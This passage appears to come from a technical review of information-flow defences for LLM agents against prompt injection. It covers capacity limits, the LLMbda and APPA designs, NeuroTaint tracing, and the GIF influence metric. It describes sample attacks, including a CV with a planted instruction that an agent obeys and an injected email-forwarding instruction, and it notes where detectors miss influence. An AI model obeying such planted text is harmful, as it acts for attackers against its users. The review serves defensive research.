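The maximum information a narrow output can carry can be calculated by counting the possible outputs, without an experiment. If a model that reads external input may return only one of eight labels, such as "invoice" or "complaint", each call passes at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Fifty calls have 8⁵⁰ = 2¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of answers, so they pass at most 150 bits, even if an attacker controls the model and adapts to every earlier answer. A reply of 200 free tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could pass up to 200 × log₂ 100,000, or about 3,300 bits.

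| What the reading model may return | Limit per call (bits) | Limit for 50 calls (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 50 |
| One of eight labels | 3 | 150 |
| One of eight labels, or an error | 3.17 | 158 |
| 200 free tokens | 3,322 | about 166,000 |

Ordinary software has to reject any output that isn't one of the eight labels, because an attacker could get the reading model to ignore a written request to use only those labels. The count of possible results must also include anything else the planning model can observe. An error message is a ninth possible result, just as a refusal adds one to the number of capabilities in Metere's filter. An attacker's ability to end the series early would add about 0.2 bits to the total of 150, and response times could add more.

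Fides's type labels don't record such a total. When Fides combines the labels of two yes-or-no answers, the result still has the yes-or-no type, so a conversation with 50 such answers has the same label as a conversation with one. A developer who wants a limit for the whole task has to count the calls separately.

Like other counts of bits, the limit doesn't measure harm. If the label "urgent" makes the assistant transfer money without asking, an attacker needs only that label. A short list of possible answers makes this danger easier to find. An engineer can't check what the agent does after every possible 200-token reply, but can check each of eight answers and require the user's approval for the dangerous ones.

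### A theorem that software has checked

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers any agent program, including programs that a language model writes while the agent runs. They designed LLMbda, a very small programming language, or calculus, with rules precise enough for proofs. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can let the model read an email in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, so programmers can write the separation of planning and reading themselves instead of relying on a fixed design. They proved their theorems in Lean, a system that checks every step of a proof, and the program that runs the agents is part of the same Lean code.

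The main theorem compares two runs that start alike except for their untrusted data. Let μ(r) and ν(r) be the probabilities that the two runs produce each trusted result r. The theorem states that there are numbers ω(r) with

μ(r) ≤ ω(r), ν(r) ≤ ω(r), and Σ ω(r) ≤ 1

If both runs always finish, μ and ν each sum to 1, so both equal ω. The untrusted data then has no influence on the trusted results.

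A run can also fail to finish, for instance when a check stops it, and the untrusted data may affect how often this happens. Suppose each run fails 2% of the time. The values of ν then add up to 0.98, so ω can exceed ν by at most 0.02 in total. Since μ is never larger than ω, changing the untrusted data can raise the probability of any trusted result by at most 2 percentage points.

The theorem holds even if the language model behaves badly, as long as developers label every source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. It treats tools and data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation.

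Useful agents need exceptions, so LLMbda lets a program relabel untrusted data as trusted. If the data is one of n fixed values, relabelling it passes at most log₂ n bits. But the basic language also lets a program relabel free text, and the trust guarantee then no longer applies to that text. Another theorem shows that relabelling data as trusted can't weaken the protection of secrets.

Garby and colleagues tested the language with an agent called Randori, which first tries out its plan on simulated data and may include relabelling in the plan. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and 65% with MiMo-v2.5, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its checks on. Part of this advantage comes from the relabelling, without which the MiMo-v2.5 figure fell to 54%. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and with 16 tasks the margins of error are about ±20 percentage points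 or more.

Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan had relabelled the new contents as trusted. The theorem is a better reason to trust the method than this low count, which is weak evidence for the labels because few attacks succeeded even when CaMeL ran without its checks (1 of 240 with GPT-5.2 and 4 of 382 with MiMo-v2.5).

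### Recovering from over-marking

Under the basic rules, a conversation's label can only become stricter, so one untrusted web page can block every later payment. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) let the agent open a temporary branch before it reads such a page. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its label. The agent reads the page there and returns its findings in a format set beforehand in the main conversation, and the branch is then deleted. The format may include choices from a list or numbers within a range, but no free text.

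The main conversation can then keep its old label if the developer has decided to trust answers in that form. Trusting them is a risk because an attacker who controls the page can still make the branch return a false answer that fits the form. The branch also can't undo its effects on the outside world, such as an email it has sent.

When a check blocks an action, APPA lists the permitted ways to proceed, such as getting a manager's approval for that one call. The check also covers data that a tool is about to read. If a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it, checking only the conversation's label before the call would miss the problem, so APPA includes the ledger's label in the check.

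Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 24 tasks from an existing security benchmark and 20 office scenarios of their own. APPA completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. In the office scenarios, the agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks. That rate fell to 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the lists of ways to proceed, so most of the completed tasks depended on recovery.

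The attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of the office runs against unprotected versions of the agent. But the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,320 different attacks would be. Two setups using Fides's methods completed 36% to 46% of the office tasks and let 26% to 35% of attacks succeed. Kravchenko and colleagues note that the policies they wrote for Fides didn't cover several of the rules in those scenarios, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better in general.

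Branches and hidden variables help only when the user's task doesn't need untrusted text to influence an action. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. The system stores the invoice with its label and gives Tuesday's planning model only the document's type, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can't change the plan. But the payment needs the account number from the invoice, and an attacker may have supplied that number.

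SPA's checks reduced successful attacks to 0.0% on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several requests in a row. They also reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the longer version. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to legitimate tasks in which outside information, such as an account number, has to determine an action. More precise tracking wouldn't recover these tasks, because the account number is correctly labeled as untrusted. Someone has to confirm the number or decide that its source may supply it.

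### Tracing influence through paraphrase and memory

Data that passes between tools can lose its labels when an agent rewrites it, or saves it in a note and reads the note in a later session. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconstruct the data's path afterwards from the agent's records. Its program, NeuroTaint, builds a graph of where each piece of text came from, and stores this history with anything the agent saves to memory.

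For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint first checks the action's content for traces of an untrusted source, comparing both wording and meaning. This can detect a confidential note that the agent has paraphrased in a report. If it finds no trace, it removes the source or replaces it with neutral text, and tests whether the agent would still have taken the action. This can detect a web page that changed which tool the agent used, even if none of the page's words appear in the action. Like other removal tests, this one could miss a source if another source contained the same information.

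Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. About 92% of the routes that NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for Fides. But Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for. Fides is also meant to block risky actions, so it treats possible influence as real. NeuroTaint works from completed records, so it can't stop a payment that the agent has already made.

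In the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list NeuroTaint and Fides among the works that had not passed peer review. They also distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause a payment without justifying it. A tool like NeuroTaint could lead an investigator to the note, but the investigator would still have to check whether it was true.

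## Estimating the flow through a single language-model call

Trust labels can't show how much each passage in a prompt affected a language model's output. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) try to measure this in *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow), which assigns a number of bits to the path from one passage to one output token. A security program could compare that number with a limit before letting an agent act.

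### From a small disturbance to a number of bits

A language model first turns each token of its prompt into an embedding, a list of thousands of numbers. GIF's definition adds a small amount of independent Gaussian noise, with mean zero and variance τ, to each number in the passage's embeddings and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. Let U be all of the added noise and Y the next token. The quantity to estimate is the mutual information I(U;Y).

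Calculating this exactly would require averaging the model's output over every possible disturbance, so Štorek and colleagues approximate it. They start with the Jacobian, J, a matrix of the rates at which each number in the model's final internal state changes with each number in the passage's embeddings. The model multiplies that state by another matrix, W, to get a score for every possible next token. A small disturbance u therefore changes the scores by about WJu.

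Fisher information converts a change in scores into a change in probabilities. If p is the list of next-token probabilities, the Fisher matrix is F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and the divergence between the probabilities with and without the disturbance is, in nats,

D ≈ ½ (WJu)ᵀ F (WJu)

The result is zero if every score rises by the same amount, because the probabilities then don't change.

Next, a simpler channel replaces the model:

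output = AU + noise, where A = F^½ W J

F^½ is the matrix whose square is F, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Štorek and colleagues chose this channel because a small disturbance is as easy to detect in its output as in the model's. The mutual information of such a channel has an exact formula, which they use as the score:

GIF = ½ log₂ det(I + τAAᵀ) = ½ Σ log₂ (1 + τλᵢ)

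Here I is the identity matrix, det is the determinant, and each λᵢ is an eigenvalue of AᵀA, which measures the output's sensitivity in one independent direction. With only one sensitive direction, this reduces to the formula used to set the amount of noise in PAC privacy.

### Two embedding numbers and two possible tokens

Suppose a passage has only two embedding numbers, and the next token is "approve" or "reject" with probability ½ each. A small increase in the first number raises the score of "approve" by 4 times as much, and a small increase in the second raises the score of "reject" by twice as much. With semicolons between the rows of each matrix,

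WJ = [4, 0; 0, 2]

F = [¼, −¼; −¼, ¼]

AᵀA = (WJ)ᵀ F (WJ) = [4, −2; −2, 1]

The determinant is the same with AᵀA in place of AAᵀ. For τ = 0.1,

det(I + 0.1 AᵀA) = 1.4 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.5

GIF = ½ log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.29 bits

The sensitivity is 5 in one direction and 0 in the other. The second direction has no effect because raising the first number by 1 and the second by 2 adds 4 to both scores.

If the scores change in exact proportion to the disturbance, the true mutual information can also be computed numerically:

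| Variance τ | GIF (bits) | True mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.76 |

The two agree closely when the disturbance is small. A choice between two tokens can carry at most 1 bit, but GIF gives 2 bits at τ = 3 because the Gaussian channel has no such limit.

Štorek and colleagues call this score a capacity, but it assumes that the disturbance is equally strong in every direction, so it isn't a maximum over all input distributions. If all of the disturbance's variance were in the sensitive direction, the score in the example would be ½ log₂ (1 + 0.2 × 5) = 0.5 bits instead of 0.29.

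Computing AᵀA exactly for a real model is slow because it takes one backward pass through the network for each number in the final state, and the tested models have up to 5,376 of those numbers. The program therefore estimates only the sum of the sensitivities, called the influence. It multiplies AᵀA by random vectors z and averages zᵀAᵀAz. In the example, z = (1, 1) gives 1 and z = (1, −1) gives 9, which average to 5, the correct sum. The Fisher susceptibility score for questions similarly adds up sensitivities over all directions.

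### What the machine-checked proof covers

The main theorem states that

I(U;Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0

where o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as τ shrinks. The theorem assumes that, within some distance of the actual prompt, the Jacobian predicts the change in the model's final state with an error no larger than a constant times the square of the disturbance's size.

The proof starts by measuring each divergence from the undisturbed output instead of the average output. This can only increase the average divergence, as it did with the museum question. For small τ, this average divergence is τ/2 times the influence, in nats. The logarithm of the determinant differs from that value by a term of order τ². Lean, the proof checker used for the LLMbda theorems, verified the argument.

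The theorem describes the limit as τ approaches zero and guarantees nothing at any particular τ. *Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) gives an example of why this matters, in which a model has two possible next tokens whose scores differ by 20u, where u is the passage's only embedding number. At the actual value, u = 1, the model is almost certain of one token and the influence is only 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, even though at u = −1 the model is just as certain of the other token.

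With τ = 1, GIF gives less than a millionth of a bit. But a disturbance with that variance makes u negative about 16% of the time, which reverses the model's choice, and the true mutual information is about 0.58 bits. The theorem still holds, because a much smaller disturbance would almost never make u negative. Using GIF as an upper limit at τ = 1 would underestimate the mutual information by a factor of about a million.

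The proof also doesn't give values for the constant or the distance in its assumption for any real model. Štorek and colleagues say that it "is not a verification of any deployed model". For the random estimate of the influence, they rely on a published guarantee that they did not prove in Lean. Their formula requires 181 multiplications for each passage and output token to keep the error to at most 10% with 95% confidence.

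The Lean code is public, and Xu and colleagues built on it to prove a related result about attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. They proved that the local flow from a passage is zero if no chain of attention leads from it to the output.

### The hiring example

Štorek and colleagues illustrate GIF with an agent that screens job applicants. Its system prompt instructs it to recommend only people with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One CV lists two years of JavaScript, some Python and a bachelor's degree, but also contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant anyway, at a salary of $200,000. The agent follows the planted instruction. GIF assigns 82 bits to the planted text, 27 to the system prompt and 16 to everything else.

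The order fits what happened, since the planted text overrode the hiring criteria. The 82 bits estimate how much the recommendation would reveal about random changes to the planted text's embeddings, so they don't mean that the applicant could choose among 2⁸² recommendations. The estimate also depends on how large the changes are, and Štorek and colleagues don't give the value of τ behind these figures.

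A different τ could even reverse the order of two passages. Suppose the output is sensitive to one passage in a single direction, with λ = 100, and to another in ten directions, with λ = 5 in each:

| Variance τ | One direction, λ = 100 (bits) | Ten directions, λ = 5 each (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 12.9 |

A longer passage also receives a larger total disturbance at the same τ, because it has more embedding numbers.

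The 82 bits also can't be the information in a single output token, which can carry at most 16.6 bits when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Štorek and colleagues attribute the figure to the whole recommendation, but they define GIF for one token and give no rule for combining several. Comparing the three passages is therefore more informative than any one of the numbers.

### Experiments on agents

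Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB contain prompt injections, and AgentDAM tests whether an agent that uses a browser reveals private information. The agents were six open-weight models: Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 4 31B, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The six baselines included an attention-based method called RTBAS, a plain gradient method, and language models used as judges.

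The first experiment used rankings instead of bits. For each action the agent proposed, GIF ranked the earlier tokens by their influence. The researchers then calculated what share of the top tokens came from the planted instruction or the private information, and checked whether this share was higher in runs where the agent broke the rules. The table gives the chance that a random run with a violation scored higher than a random run without one, using the top 50 tokens and averaging over the six models:

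| Benchmark | GIF | Plain gradients | RTBAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 91% | 90% | 84% |
| MSB | 92% | 92% | 76% |
| AgentDAM | 75% | 74% | 57% |

GIF clearly beat RTBAS but barely improved on plain gradients. The gradient method measures only how a token affects the score of the output token the model chose. Gradient size is an older measure of influence, which *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses as a baseline. Most of GIF's success in this experiment therefore seems to come from measuring local sensitivity, which plain gradients also do, and the results provide little evidence about whether its estimates in bits are accurate.

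The experiment also relied on knowing which tokens belonged to the attack, information a deployed program wouldn't have. Štorek and colleagues claim that GIF finds almost all violations (near-perfect recall) even without a second model to judge the evidence. The claim is hard to assess because they publish no false-positive rate for this setting, and a detector that flags every run would also have perfect recall.

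GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, did the same ranking task on a sample of the runs. GIF scored 11.2% higher, averaged over several cutoffs, and cost $15.98 per agent model, compared with $147.90 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 matched or beat GIF only for Gemma 4 31B.

A large influence isn't necessarily harmful, so the second experiment used a language model to judge whether to allow the action. GIF selected one to three influential passages, and the model read these with a little context. Depending on the model and the measure, scores were between 0.97 and 1.22 times those of the same model reading the full record. The smallest model, Qwen 3 8B, improved most. Its F1 score rose by 9% to 12%, and its F2 score, which gives more weight to finding violations than to avoiding false alarms, rose by up to 17% on average.

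With three passages selected by GIF, Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 as a judge on AgentDojo and MSB at less than 1/81 of the cost. Most of that saving comes from using a much smaller judge. GIF itself reduced the tokens the judge processed by 63% to 73% on these benchmarks when it selected one passage. The reduction was only about a fifth on AgentDAM, where the records were already short.

Computing GIF requires access to a model's internals, which most commercial developers don't release. To test whether another model could be used instead, Štorek and colleagues used Qwen 3 0.6B to analyse runs by Qwen 3 32B and by GPT-OSS 120B, which is 200 times its size. F1 changed by at most 0.7 percentage points compared with using the original model. The small model evidently picks out passages that are just as useful to a judge, but this doesn't show that the flow in bits is the same in both models, because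 the judge never sees the bits.

The random estimates are also better at ranking influence than at measuring it. On 150 output tokens, even the setting that used the least compute gave a rank correlation of 0.96 with the exact influence. The setting that used the most compute gave a correlation of 0.99, but its scores still had a relative error of 36%.

In one AgentDojo run, an attacker planted an instruction to forward an email to the attacker's address. The agent wrote to that address but sent details of a calendar event instead, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the flow into the address to the planted text. An engineer would want to know about this run because the attacker had chosen who received the message.

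### Small disturbances and real text

Attackers replace words, which moves an embedding far in one step, or add sentences, which changes the number of embeddings. They can't add Gaussian noise to embeddings. Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is local and doesn't cover arbitrary changes to the prompt.

GIF can be too low because it is a local measure. When the mail assistant reads an ordinary message, slightly disturbing the embeddings won't produce the phrase that makes it forward the inbox. GIF could therefore be close to zero for every ordinary message, although the assistant's capacity is 1 bit. GIF can also be too high, because most disturbed embeddings don't correspond to any token, and the model may be sensitive in directions that no real text can reach. At best, GIF measures how much a given passage influences one call, not how much influence an attacker could have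 with another passage.

GIF can miss influence within a single call when the model is confident. *GrAInS* (2025) notes that plain gradients can saturate, and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives because a gradient can be zero even when a larger change would alter the output. The Fisher matrix has the same weakness, since it shrinks towards zero as the probability of one token approaches 1. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B gave one token more than 99% of the probability in about one in five outputs.

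They tested GIF on prompts from open-source programs, where a template has slots for a user's question, a document or other data. The task was to decide which slots the output had used. Three large language models, working from fixed rules, supplied the correct answers. Xu and colleagues' own method, Sightline, records how much attention the output pays to each slot and learns from labelled examples which kinds of attention indicate real use. They tried GIF on the next token alone and as a sum over 32 output tokens. The ranges cover four models:

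| Method | Accuracy (macro-F1) | Correct rankings, most confident fifth of outputs | Unused slots ruled out while missing about 1% of used ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81–87 | 91–96% | 44–66% |
| GIF, 32 tokens | 60–68 | 63–75% | 1–12% |
| GIF, next token | 47–61 | 49–65% | 1–4% |

(Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for used and unused slots. A method that calls every slot used scores about 47.)

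These results come from a rival team that wrote its own version of GIF. The team also tested something slightly different, counting a slot as used if it determined the output, even if small disturbances to the slot would have had no effect. But a security program needs to detect that kind of influence, so the poor results on confident outputs are a serious problem for GIF.

The two sets of experiments may be compatible. When a model is confident, the Fisher matrix lowers the scores of all the passages in a prompt together, so their ranking can stay the same. Štorek and colleagues mostly tested the ranking of tokens within a run, whereas Xu and colleagues applied one threshold across many prompts. Such a threshold, like a limit in bits, requires a score of a given size to mean the same thing in every prompt.

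Xu and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo attacks on a Qwen3-8B agent and scored the total flow from the planted text. Sightline ranked real attacks correctly 85% of the time, compared with between 45% and 74% for GIF and six other baselines. Štorek and colleagues had reported 93% for GIF with the same model, but they scored the share of top tokens, so Xu and colleagues' test isn't a direct replication.

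Small scores need careful interpretation. In an AgentDAM case, an agent turned a user's private notes into a public comment that included a neighbour's name but not a home address. GIF assigned the address zero flow, which Štorek and colleagues describe as certifying that no flow occurred. The zero score shows only that small disturbances to the address would not have changed the comment. A different address might have changed it, as in the example where the influence was almost zero but the model's choice reversed at u = −1.

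Replacing the passage with real text avoids the problem with embeddings. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) swaps a token for similar ones from the vocabulary and compares samples of the model's answers. In Xu and colleagues' tests, replacing a slot's content with an alternative written by a language model gave a macro-F1 of 79 to 81, well above GIF, but writing each alternative took about 16 seconds. Trying one replacement isn't enough. Among 906 of Qwen3-8B's most confident cases, Xu and colleagues found 84 in which that alternative left the output unchanged but another value changed it.
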